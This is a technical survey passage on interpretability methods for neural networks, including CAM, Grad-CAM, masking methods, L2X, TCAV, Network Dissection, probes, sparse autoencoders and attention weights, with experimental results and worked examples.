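Swapping the two sums turns a total over feature maps into a total over positions. Enlarging M, the class activation map, to the size of the photograph gives a heat map. Each class has its own weights, so each has its own map. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the rounded top and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat part below.

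Many networks of the time ended in several fully connected layers, which mix information from all positions in the image. To use CAM on them, Zhou and colleagues had to remove those layers, add a new convolutional layer and the pooling step, and retrain the networks. This usually lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. AlexNet's error rose the most, from 42.6% to 51.1%, although adding two more convolutional layers brought it down to 44.9%.

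Zhou and colleagues' networks could locate objects without training on marked positions. To locate an object, they drew a box around the largest connected area where the class activation map exceeded 20% of its maximum. Their best network had a localisation error of 37.1% on ImageNet when allowed five guesses, compared with 46.4% for Simonyan and colleagues' gradient maps and 34.2% for an AlexNet trained with marked positions.

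### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) produces similar maps without rebuilding or retraining the network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced CAM's output weights with gradients. The method runs the image through the network and takes the class score y before its conversion to a probability. It then works backwards from y, but only as far as the last convolutional layer, to find how much y would change with each activation there. Averaging these derivatives over the Z positions of feature map Aₖ gives the map's weight:

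αₖ = (1/Z) Σₚ ∂y/∂Aₖ(p)

The heat map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

L(p) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(p))

Suppose there are two 2×2 feature maps, [[4, 0], [0, 0]] with weight 0.5 and [[0, 4], [0, 4]] with weight −0.25. Their weighted sum is [[2, −1], [0, −1]], and the ReLU turns this into [[2, 0], [0, 0]], so only the top-left cell stays positive. The right-hand column counted against the class, perhaps because it shows a different object, but the heatmap doesn't show this. Selvaraju and colleagues also suggested reversing the sign of the gradients to show such regions, which in this example gives [[0, 1], [0, 1]] after the ReLU.

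Averaging the derivatives can also hide evidence. If a four-cell feature map has derivatives of +1 in two cells and −1 in the other two, its weight is zero, even if the map is active only where the derivative is +1. This doesn't happen in the networks that CAM requires, because each map's derivative is the same at every position and proportional to its output weight. Grad-CAM therefore highlights the same regions as CAM in those networks.

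Grad-CAM also works on networks that caption pictures or answer questions about them, because y can be any output with a gradient. When one network was asked the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for "red" highlighted the hydrant's lower part and the map for "yellow" highlighted its cap.

### What Grad-CAM's tests showed

On ImageNet, Selvaraju and colleagues compared an unmodified VGG-16 network with the version rebuilt for CAM.

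| Method | Localisation error, one guess | Localisation error, five guesses | Classification error, one guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% |
| CAM | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% |

Grad-CAM did slightly better with one guess and slightly worse with five. A correct answer requires both the right class and the right box, so its lead with one guess may come from the more accurate classifier rather than better maps. Grad-CAM's main advantage is that the user keeps the original network.

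A Grad-CAM map for VGG-16 has only 14 by 14 cells, too few to show a cat's stripes. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the enlarged map by the output of guided backpropagation. To test whether the result was specific to a class, Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 online workers maps for photographs containing two kinds of object and asked which kind each map depicted. The workers were right in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. They weren't shown plain Grad-CAM maps. Guided Grad-CAM also inherits guided backpropagation's faults, and it did poorly in later randomisation tests, while plain Grad-CAM did not.

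In another experiment, 54 workers compared maps from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet for pictures that both networks classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive scores favoured VGG-16, the average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. Workers could therefore identify the better network from either kind of map, and adding Grad-CAM helped only a little.

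Selvaraju and colleagues also trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. It scored 82% on a separate test, but misclassified some female doctors and male nurses. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of pictures the same, the retrained network scored 90% on a more balanced test. The researchers found the cause through the maps, though counting the men and women in the training pictures would also have revealed the imbalance.

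A Grad-CAM map can look convincing even for a class that the network has rejected. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99% and gave "boxer" and "tiger cat" probabilities near zero. The maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still located the animals, which the researchers took as evidence of robustness. However, the maps showed only where features of a dog or cat were, not why the network predicted "airliner".

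Two variants address limitations of Grad-CAM. According to *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025), Grad-CAM++ covers objects more completely when an image contains several of the same class, and Layer-CAM produces sharper maps by combining deep layers with shallower, more detailed ones.

### Learned masks

Grad-CAM infers a region's importance from the network's internals. Masking tests it by changing the picture, but a sliding square can try only one region at a time. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, used gradient descent to find the most damaging region of any shape. Their mask m gives each pixel a value from 1 (keep) to 0 (delete), and the method minimises

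λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f(Φ(x; m))

where Φ(x; m) is the image after deletion, f is the class score, ‖1 − m‖₁ is the total amount deleted, and λ sets the penalty for deleting more. "Deleting" can mean blurring the pixels, replacing them with a constant colour or adding noise. A second version looks for the smallest region that preserves the score when everything else is deleted. The two can give different answers. If either of two regions is enough for the network's answer, as in "1 OR 1", the deletion mask has to cover both, while the preservation mask needs only one.

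Masks learned with the basic method often fooled the network instead of removing the object. One mask added swirls around the rim of a cup, and another added sharp marks to the sky but left the pole it was supposed to delete. Fong and Vedaldi therefore learned a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells and enlarged it, penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and shifted the image slightly at random.

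Anyone can check a mask, because it is an edit to the picture. For one photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Editing the picture by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more, and many training pictures of chocolate sauce seemed to include spoons. In a photograph of a truck, another method highlighted the rear bumper, but hiding the bumper raised the truck's score from 0.717 to 0.850.

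The size of the mask depends on λ, which has no natural value. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) instead fixes the mask's area and searches for the region of that size that best preserves the score. It repeats this for several sizes and reports the smallest region that scores as high as the full image. In one example, about 15% of a photograph of a porcupine scored higher than the full image.

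### Random masks

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) needs no gradients. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide random parts of an image thousands of times, run the network on each version and average the masks, giving more weight to those that left a high score:

S(p) ≈ (1 / (N · E[M])) Σᵢ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(p)

Here N is the number of masks, Mᵢ(p) is 1 if mask i keeps pixel p and 0 otherwise, x ⊙ Mᵢ is the masked image, and E[M] is the chance that a mask keeps a pixel. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that S(p) is essentially the average score when pixel p is visible.

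This average handles "1 OR 1" better than a sliding square does. Suppose a picture has three regions, each visible half the time, and the network outputs 1 if it receives either of the first two. The output is always 1 when the first or second region is visible, and averages 3/4 when the third is visible. RISE therefore ranks both useful regions above the irrelevant one. But the irrelevant region still scores 3/4, so only differences within a map are informative.

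Each mask starts as a 7-by-7 grid of cells, which RISE enlarges smoothly and shifts at random, because masking pixels independently would require far more samples and could trigger erratic changes in the score. In one example, a network had labelled a picture of sheep partly as "cow", and RISE traced that label to the only black sheep. RISE's maps can be noisy, especially when objects differ in size.

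Petsiuk and colleagues tested the maps by removing pixels in order of importance and measuring the area under the curve of the class probability as it fell. On ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108, compared with 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM (lower is better). The test suits RISE because it blanks out pixels much as RISE does when making the map.

### Networks trained to select features

The learned mask and RISE have to be run from scratch on each image. A selector network instead learns from many examples which features to pick, and then explains a new input in one pass. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018) contrasts this single pass with the hundreds of forward and backward passes needed to optimise a mask.

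Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced L2X, which selects a fixed number of features that tell as much as possible about the black box's answer. A second network, g, receives only the selected features, with everything else set to zero, and tries to predict that answer. L2X trains both networks together to maximise

E[log g(y | x_S)]

where x_S contains the selected features and g(y | x_S) is the probability that g gives to the black box's answer y. It needs only the black box's outputs. For a network that distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s, L2X chose 4 of 49 patches per image. Given those patches alone, the original network repeated its answer in 95.8% of cases.

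But Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that joint training has a loophole. They trained L2X to select one pixel from each handwritten digit, and the second network still identified the digits with 96.0% accuracy. No single pixel contains that much information. The selector had recognised the digit itself and encoded it in the pixel's position, which the second network had learned to decode, so the chosen pixel didn't explain the prediction.

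The selector can also leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain, for whom a blood test for heart injury determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. The selector can use the blood test to choose between them and then report only the scan. Their alternative, REAL-X, first trains the second network on random selections, which contain no code for it to learn.

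### Cost, access and detail

| Method | Access needed | Computation per input | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | Feature maps and weights of a network with global average pooling | One forward pass | 14 × 14 cells |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps and gradients of a convolutional network | One forward and part of a backward pass | 14 × 14 cells for VGG-16 |
| Learned mask | Gradients | 300 steps, each with a forward and backward pass | 28 × 28 cells, smoothed |
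| Extremal perturbations | Gradients | 1,600 steps for each mask size | Smooth region with a clear edge |
| RISE | Outputs only | 4,000 to 8,000 forward passes | Average of shifted 7 × 7 grids |
| L2X | Outputs only, for a large set of examples | One pass through the selector, after training | Selected words or patches |

RISE's computation is more manageable than it looks because, as Sarpong and Commey note, its runs are independent and can be done in parallel.

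More computation doesn't reliably give better maps. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest point falls on the named object. Fong and colleagues ran this test on PASCAL VOC photographs. With VGG-16, extremal perturbations scored 88.0%, RISE 86.9% and Grad-CAM 86.6%. With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 90.4%, extremal perturbations 88.9% and RISE 86.4%. Always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.6%. A map that correctly shows the network relying on the background, such as the road behind a car, counts as a miss.

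### Masked images are unlike the training data

All masking methods share a weakness. A photograph with a grey or black hole is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the picture is strange rather than because the hidden part mattered. Masking can even add new evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval piece of a picture on a plain background may look like a balloon to the classifier.

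Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured the problem by blacking out small squares in ImageNet pictures. ResNet-50 classified a flatworm picture as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were missing. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were removed first, and with a quarter of the picture gone, they were mostly unrelated to the original object.

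The colour used to hide patches also affects the explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different colours for the hidden patches, and the explanations agreed barely more than random ones did. Hiding the patches that LIME ranked highest changed the network's answers about as quickly as hiding random patches. For this network, neither the explanation nor the usual test of it could separate important patches from unimportant ones.

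Blurring is the simplest remedy. It avoids sharp edges and new colours, but a blurred patch is still unusual in an otherwise sharp photograph and may leave enough information for the network to recognise the object.

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, filled the masked region with plausible content from a generative model. Their method, FIDO, learns the probability of keeping each pixel and takes about a minute per picture. On 1,971 pictures, the version with the strongest generative model highlighted the least area outside the box marking the object. This suggests fewer artefacts, though the measure would also count it as an error if the classifier really did rely on the background. FIDO had to replace fewer pixels than Fong and Vedaldi's method to lower the class score. That test filled masked regions with the same generative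 model that FIDO used, but versions of FIDO with other generative models also did better than versions that used blur or plain colours.

Infilling also changes what masking measures. It estimates the classifier's average score over plausible contents of the hidden region, given the rest of the image, which is the image equivalent of SHAP's conditional definition. If a mask hides one wheel of a car, the generative model may redraw the wheel, and the score will then hardly change even if the classifier was using that wheel.

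Another remedy is to train the classifier on masked images. When Jain and colleagues removed half the squares at random during training, ResNet-50 became much less sensitive to missing squares. ROAR, a test of explanations, also relies on retraining. But retraining produces a different network, whose explanations may not apply to the original.

### Vision transformers

Vision transformers, which apply attention to images, offer a neater way to remove a region. They process a picture as a set of patches, so the user can drop a patch without replacing it. Jain and colleagues found that when large parts of the picture were missing, a vision transformer usually kept its answer or changed it to a related one. With this model, removing the patches that LIME ranked highest changed the answers much faster than removing random ones. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*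 (2025) similarly gives examples that transformers classified correctly after patches were dropped, but that ResNet-50 misclassified when the same patches were masked.

Nguyen and colleagues consider CAM methods such as Grad-CAM unsuitable for vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps. Researchers have instead combined attention weights across layers or with gradients. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study of collapsed lungs in which attention-based maps matched the abnormal areas better than Grad-CAM did, and physicians rated them higher. They also cite a chest X-ray study in which common methods, including Grad-CAM, often failed tests of reproducibility or of sensitivity to the network's weights.

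A map that falls on the object may still misrepresent what the network uses. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on pictures of clothing with planted shortcuts, such as a coloured square in the corner. Some training methods pushed the networks' attribution maps (plain gradients, not Grad-CAM) towards the clothing. These methods raised the maps' measured agreement with the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points when the shortcuts no longer matched the labels. Training on pictures that showed only the clothing improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

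## Looking inside networks: neurons, probes and concepts

A heat map shows which part of a picture affected a network's answer, but not what the network recognised there. If the map highlights a dog's head, the network could have used the ears, the fur or the shape of the snout. To find out, researchers study the hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output. They look for meaning both in single units and in weighted combinations of many units, called directions.

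### Feature visualisation

Feature visualisation generates a picture that strongly activates a chosen unit. It starts from random noise and repeatedly changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation:

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

Here x is the picture, a is the unit's activation and η sets the size of each step. The network's weights stay fixed. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) applied the technique to GoogLeNet, an image classifier also called InceptionV1, usually taking 2,560 steps per picture. To visualise a class, they maximised its score rather than its probability, because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the other classes less likely.

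Without further constraints, an image optimised to activate a unit is mostly fine-grained noise. The network learned from natural pictures, so its training doesn't stop a unit from responding to patterns that never occur in them. Olah and colleagues thought these patterns were closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. The architecture also contributes, because convolution and pooling layers that skip positions give some pixels larger gradients than their neighbours, in a checkerboard pattern that builds up over many optimisation steps.

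Researchers suppress the noise with regularisers, which push the picture towards a more natural structure. One kind penalises differences between neighbouring pixels or blurs the picture at every step, but this also weakens real edges. Another shifts, rotates and rescales the picture at random before each step, so patterns that work only in one exact position gain little. Olah and colleagues used rotations of up to 5 degrees and shifts of up to 16 pixels. A third kind allows only pictures that are plausible under a generative model. It gives the most realistic results, but a viewer can't tell which details come from the network and which from the generative model.

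A simpler alternative is to collect the photographs that activate a unit most. These are realistic, but they don't show whether the unit responds to an object or to something that usually appears beside it.

Generated pictures can mislead too, because each shows only one way to activate the unit. For one GoogLeNet unit, the picture resembled the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. Olah and colleagues then generated several pictures at once and penalised similarity between them. Some of these had no eyes, but they shared the texture of fur. The photographs that activated the unit included a spoon with a similar colour and texture. For another unit, the pictures showed cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues took this as a sign that single neurons may be the wrong units for understanding a network.

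### Combining visualisation with attribution

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) combined feature visualisation with attribution, because a picture of what activates a unit doesn't show whether the unit affected a particular prediction. Its interface labels each feature map in a layer with a generated picture instead of an index number, and estimates the map's contribution to a class score by multiplying activations by gradients. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, a user can see that a floppy-ear detector supported the classification and where in the photograph it was active.

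This estimate has the same weaknesses as gradient × input, including saturation. The paper acknowledged that no attribution method was clearly right, and its interface was designed to let users substitute another.

The amount of detail was another problem, since a layer can have hundreds of feature maps and tens of thousands of neurons. The interface used non-negative matrix factorisation to reduce them to a few groups. This method approximates a large table of activations as a sum of a few simple patterns without negative values. The groups are specific to one photograph, so they have to be recomputed for each new one.

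The Activation Atlas, which Carter, Armstrong and colleagues published in 2019, gives a global view of a network's activations. They ran a million pictures through GoogLeNet and recorded a layer's activations at one random position in each. They then used an algorithm to arrange these activations on a plane so that similar ones lay close together. They divided the plane into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell and generated a picture for each average. They also used attribution to show which classes each cell supported.

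The atlas was useful for comparing similar classes. Noodles appeared among the patterns that supported "wok" over "frying pan", and pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan changed the network's classification to "wok". As with the horse tags that Lapuschkin and colleagues found, editing the picture gave stronger evidence of what the network relied on than the visualisation that prompted the edit.

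### Network Dissection

A person still has to judge what a generated picture shows. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced this judgement with a measurement. They assembled Broden, a collection of pictures labelled with 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, objects, parts of objects and scenes. Most labels mark exact pixels, but texture and scene labels apply to whole pictures.

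For each unit, Network Dissection finds the level that only 0.5% of its activations exceed across all positions in all pictures. It enlarges the unit's feature map to the size of the picture and marks the areas above that level. It then compares the marked area M with the area L that people labelled with a concept:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

IoU (intersection over union) is the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in either, with both counts totalled over the whole collection. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04.

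This threshold is lenient. Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, people labelled 1,000 pixels as "dog", and 100 pixels are in both sets. The IoU is 100/1,900, or about 0.053, so the unit counts as a dog detector even though 90% of the pixels it marks are not dogs. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, found much better detectors for buses and aeroplanes, with an IoU above 0.25.

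The researchers checked the labels on an AlexNet trained to recognise places. They first identified the units for which online workers accepted a human-written description. Other workers then judged whether the human descriptions and the automatic labels fitted the image patches that activated these units most.

| Convolutional layer | Units with an accepted description | Colour or texture units | Object units | Human descriptions judged correct | Automatic labels judged correct |
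|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 55 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 98 | 22 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 108 | 109 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 91 | 127 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 35 | 114 | 91% | 71% |

Units in the early layers respond to colours and textures, while those in later layers respond to objects, as Zeiler and Fergus had found by eye. The automatic labels were worst in the first layer, where Broden's vocabulary often had no suitable word.

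ResNet had detectors for the largest number of different concepts in its last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Changing the IoU threshold changed these numbers but not the order. Networks trained to recognise places had more detectors than those trained to recognise objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. A network trained to colour black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its inputs had no colour.

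### The rotation test

Earlier work had suggested that single units were no more meaningful than random combinations of units. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the 256 activations in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. A rotation replaces each activation with a weighted sum of all 256, chosen so that the next layer could reverse it exactly. If single units were no more meaningful than these combinations, the rotated layer should have had detectors for about as many concepts as the original, but it had detectors for 80% fewer.

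The network didn't need these readable units to be accurate. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers above, accuracy was 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it. In one comparison, batch normalisation, which rescales activations to speed up training, greatly reduced the number of detectors but slightly raised accuracy.

Network Dissection shows that single units tend to match human concepts better than random directions do. It doesn't show that each unit has only one meaning, because it keeps only the best-matching concept for each unit. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, the method labels it with whichever scored higher.

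### Linear probes

Units with recognisable roles also appear in networks for text. In 2015, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei trained recurrent networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux operating system. They coloured each character by the activation of one cell, a unit that carries information forward through the text. Most cells had no obvious interpretation, but one was active inside quotation marks, another's activation varied with the position along a line, and others responded to comments or the nesting of code.

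Information may also be spread across many units. Alain and Bengio proposed linear probes in 2016 to detect such information. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from a layer's activations, while the network stays unchanged. If the probe does well on new inputs, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the property. Alain and Bengio trained a probe on each layer of image classifiers to predict the image's class, and found that accuracy improved steadily with depth.

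A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but the network may not use it. For example, a bank's network might carry enough information to identify an applicant's ethnicity without that information affecting any decision. The probe may also have learned the task on its own. A flexible probe with enough examples could memorise which words are nouns even if the network represented only which word it was reading.

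Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to test whether a probe's accuracy reflects what the network encodes or what the probe itself has learned. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict these labels, which a probe can do only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Linear probes and probes with a hidden layer identified parts of speech about equally well, but the linear probes were much more selective, so their accuracy is better evidence of what the network encodes.

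Even a highly selective probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. Testing that requires changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes.

Researchers can also test probes on untrained networks. According to Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, probes can give plausible results even when a network's weights are random. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which faulty statistics produced apparent signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. A random network still passes on information about its input, so a probe may succeed even though the network has learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each finding against explicit alternatives, such as a random network.

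### Testing with concept activation vectors

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) measures how a class score would change if a layer's activations moved towards a concept. Users define the concept with examples, so it doesn't have to be one the network was trained to label (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*).

To test whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" prediction, a user collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, and runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer. The user then trains a linear classifier, in effect a probe, to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.

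TCAV then takes a photograph x of a zebra and computes the directional derivative

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the layer's activations, h is the "zebra" score as a function of those activations, and v has length 1. S(x) gives the rate at which the score would change if the activations moved slightly towards "striped". The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.

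Suppose a layer has two units and v = (0.6, 0.8).

| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | S(x) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 |
| B | (0.5, −0.25) | 0.1 |
| C | (2, −1) | 0.4 |
| D | (−1, 0.5) | −0.2 |

S(x) is positive for three of the four photographs, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Photographs A and B count equally, although the prediction for A is ten times as sensitive to stripes. The score is easy to read but doesn't measure how strongly a concept matters. TCAV also relies on ordinary gradients, so it can miss a concept whose effect has saturated.

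### The significance test

Even a random set of pictures produces a vector. A meaningless vector should raise the class score about as often as it lowers it, so its TCAV scores should average 0.5 over many runs. A single run can still give a score near 0 or 1 because photographs of the same class may have similar gradients.

Kim and colleagues therefore retrained the vector many times, typically 500, against different random pictures. They used a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differed from 0.5, with a stricter threshold because they tested more than one hypothesis. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important of the textures compared.

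A concept that passes the test may still have a small effect, because 500 runs are enough to detect a slight difference from 0.5. The test also can't show that v represents what the user intended. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", pinstripes came first, probably because the example photographs showed executives in suits. Sorting pictures this way is a useful check on the examples.

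### What TCAV found

Several TCAV results matched common sense, such as the importance of red for fire engines. Others revealed possible biases, with "female" highly relevant to "apron" and the score for "ping-pong ball" sensitive to one ethnic group. With only 30 pictures per concept, TCAV also found that arms mattered for "dumbbell", which agreed with an earlier visualisation of a dumbbell with an arm attached.

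Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For grade 4, the signs doctors use had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. But for grade 1, a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 also had a high score. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the doctor the researchers consulted wanted to reduce the aneurysm's importance for grade 1.

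The example shows how an expert could discover a disagreement with a network, but it doesn't fully explain the network's mistakes. The TCAV score shows that aneurysms raised the score for grade 1, but they would lead the network to choose grade 2 only if they raised the score for grade 2 even more.

### The planted captions

To test TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption written on it. For one network, the caption always named the object. For the others, a random word replaced the correct caption in some or all of the pictures. The researchers then measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to see whether it relied on the object or the word.

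All four networks relied mainly on the object to identify cabs, and TCAV gave the object the higher score. For cucumbers, the networks varied in how much they relied on the object, and its TCAV score rose with accuracy on the pictures without captions.

The researchers also showed 50 online workers saliency maps for two of the networks, made with Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. The workers rated how important the object and the caption were to the network. The maps led them to the correct answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The workers were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

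This is strong evidence against using those maps to decide between two visible cues. It's weaker evidence that TCAV helps people, because no workers saw TCAV results. TCAV also had an advantage because the researchers already knew which two concepts to test.

### Discovering concepts automatically

A user of TCAV can miss a concept by not thinking of it. Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues introduced Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE) in 2019 to extract candidate concepts from images. ACE cuts images of one class into patches of several sizes, enlarges each patch to the network's input size and records the resulting activations in a chosen layer. It then groups patches with similar activations, discards outliers and gives each group a TCAV score.

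In an Inception network, the most important group for "basketball" showed the players' jerseys, not the ball. Few users would have thought to test jerseys, so ACE can reveal shortcuts that TCAV alone would miss. But ACE can find only concepts that fit in a patch, and a person still has to decide what the patches in a group have in common. Enlarged patches are also unlike the training photographs, the same problem masking methods have.

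### Circuits and sparse autoencoders

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues later studied circuits, which are groups of units together with the weights that connect them. In 2020, they published an example where a car detector in InceptionV1 appeared to pass its signal to several units that mainly detected dogs. Researchers call units with apparently unrelated roles polysemantic. Superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has units, became the leading explanation for them.

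A layer with two units, for example, can represent three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart. To read off one concept, a later unit takes the dot product of the activations and that concept's direction. If only a different concept is active, the result is −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. This works well if the concepts rarely occur together, but both of the layer's units respond to more than one concept. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) used probes limited to a few neurons and found signs of superposition in language models, as well as neurons with a single meaning.

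Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons were not a natural unit for human understanding and turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations h as a sum of learned directions dᵢ, usually many more than the layer has units. Training minimises

‖h − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

where fᵢ is the strength of direction i and λ penalises using many directions at once. Unlike TCAV, the method needs no examples of a concept, but someone has to work out afterwards what each direction means. It also explains an approximation of the layer, and Méloux and colleagues list it among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks.

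### The return to neurons in 2026

Several groups have since argued that the move away from neurons was premature. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that the neurons in a language model's feed-forward blocks were as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as sparse autoencoders.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay for the company Goodfire, Cammarata withdrew the earlier interpretation of the car circuit. Superposition would require a later unit to recombine the signals from the dog units to recover the car, and no unit does this. Cammarata blames the unreadable units in InceptionV1's last layer on faults in its architecture. In a version with modern improvements to the design but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the units in that layer were easy to interpret.

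Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many apparently unrelated functions seem to develop from each other during training. For example, one neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

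Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and says the percentages depend on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as one job. Deciding what counts as one job is difficult because an investigator who can see how a neuron developed may be able to connect almost any two jobs.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested descriptions of neurons in a less subjective way. A second model read a description of a neuron and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time, but the comparison was with random text, which is probably easy to rule out. In a harder test, activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

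They also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same error limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word or word fragment fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron in a large model is readable, an explanation of a single prediction could involve far too many neurons for a person to follow.

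In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic examined what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result doesn't rule out unrelated roles in different contexts, because a neuron could respond to a cat in one picture and a car in another without ever contributing both together.

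The number of meanings a neuron appears to have can depend on whether a researcher looks at its inputs or its outputs. For example, a neuron in a Llama model promotes the name "John" both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has two unrelated roles if judged by the inputs that activate it, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases.

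The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons were useful as well as readable. Neurons chosen without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on such examples.

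## Explaining text models: attention weights and extracted rationales

Many text models of this period had attention layers, which gave each word a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Researchers coloured the words of a text by weight and presented the result as an explanation of which words the model had relied on. Three papers in 2019 tested whether the weights could be interpreted this way.

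### Attention as a weighted average

In a typical classifier, an encoder turns each word t into a list of numbers hₜ. The attention layer scores the words, converts the scores into weights αₜ and passes on

h = Σ αₜhₜ

The final layer then predicts from h alone. Suppose the text is "a dull film", each hₜ is a single number, and negative numbers are evidence of a bad review. The attention layer assigns weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 to the three words. The table shows the average h, first with these weights and then with the weights of "a" and "dull" swapped.

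| Encoder | a | dull | film | h, original weights | h, swapped weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats each word separately | 0 | −2 | 0 | −1.40 | −0.20 |
| Reads the whole sentence | −1.4 | −1.5 | −1.4 | −1.47 | −1.41 |

With the first encoder, the whole result depends on "dull", so moving its weight to other words removes almost all the negative evidence. The second encoder spreads that evidence across all three words before attention is applied, so moving the weight barely changes the result. A heat map of the original weights would look the same for both encoders.

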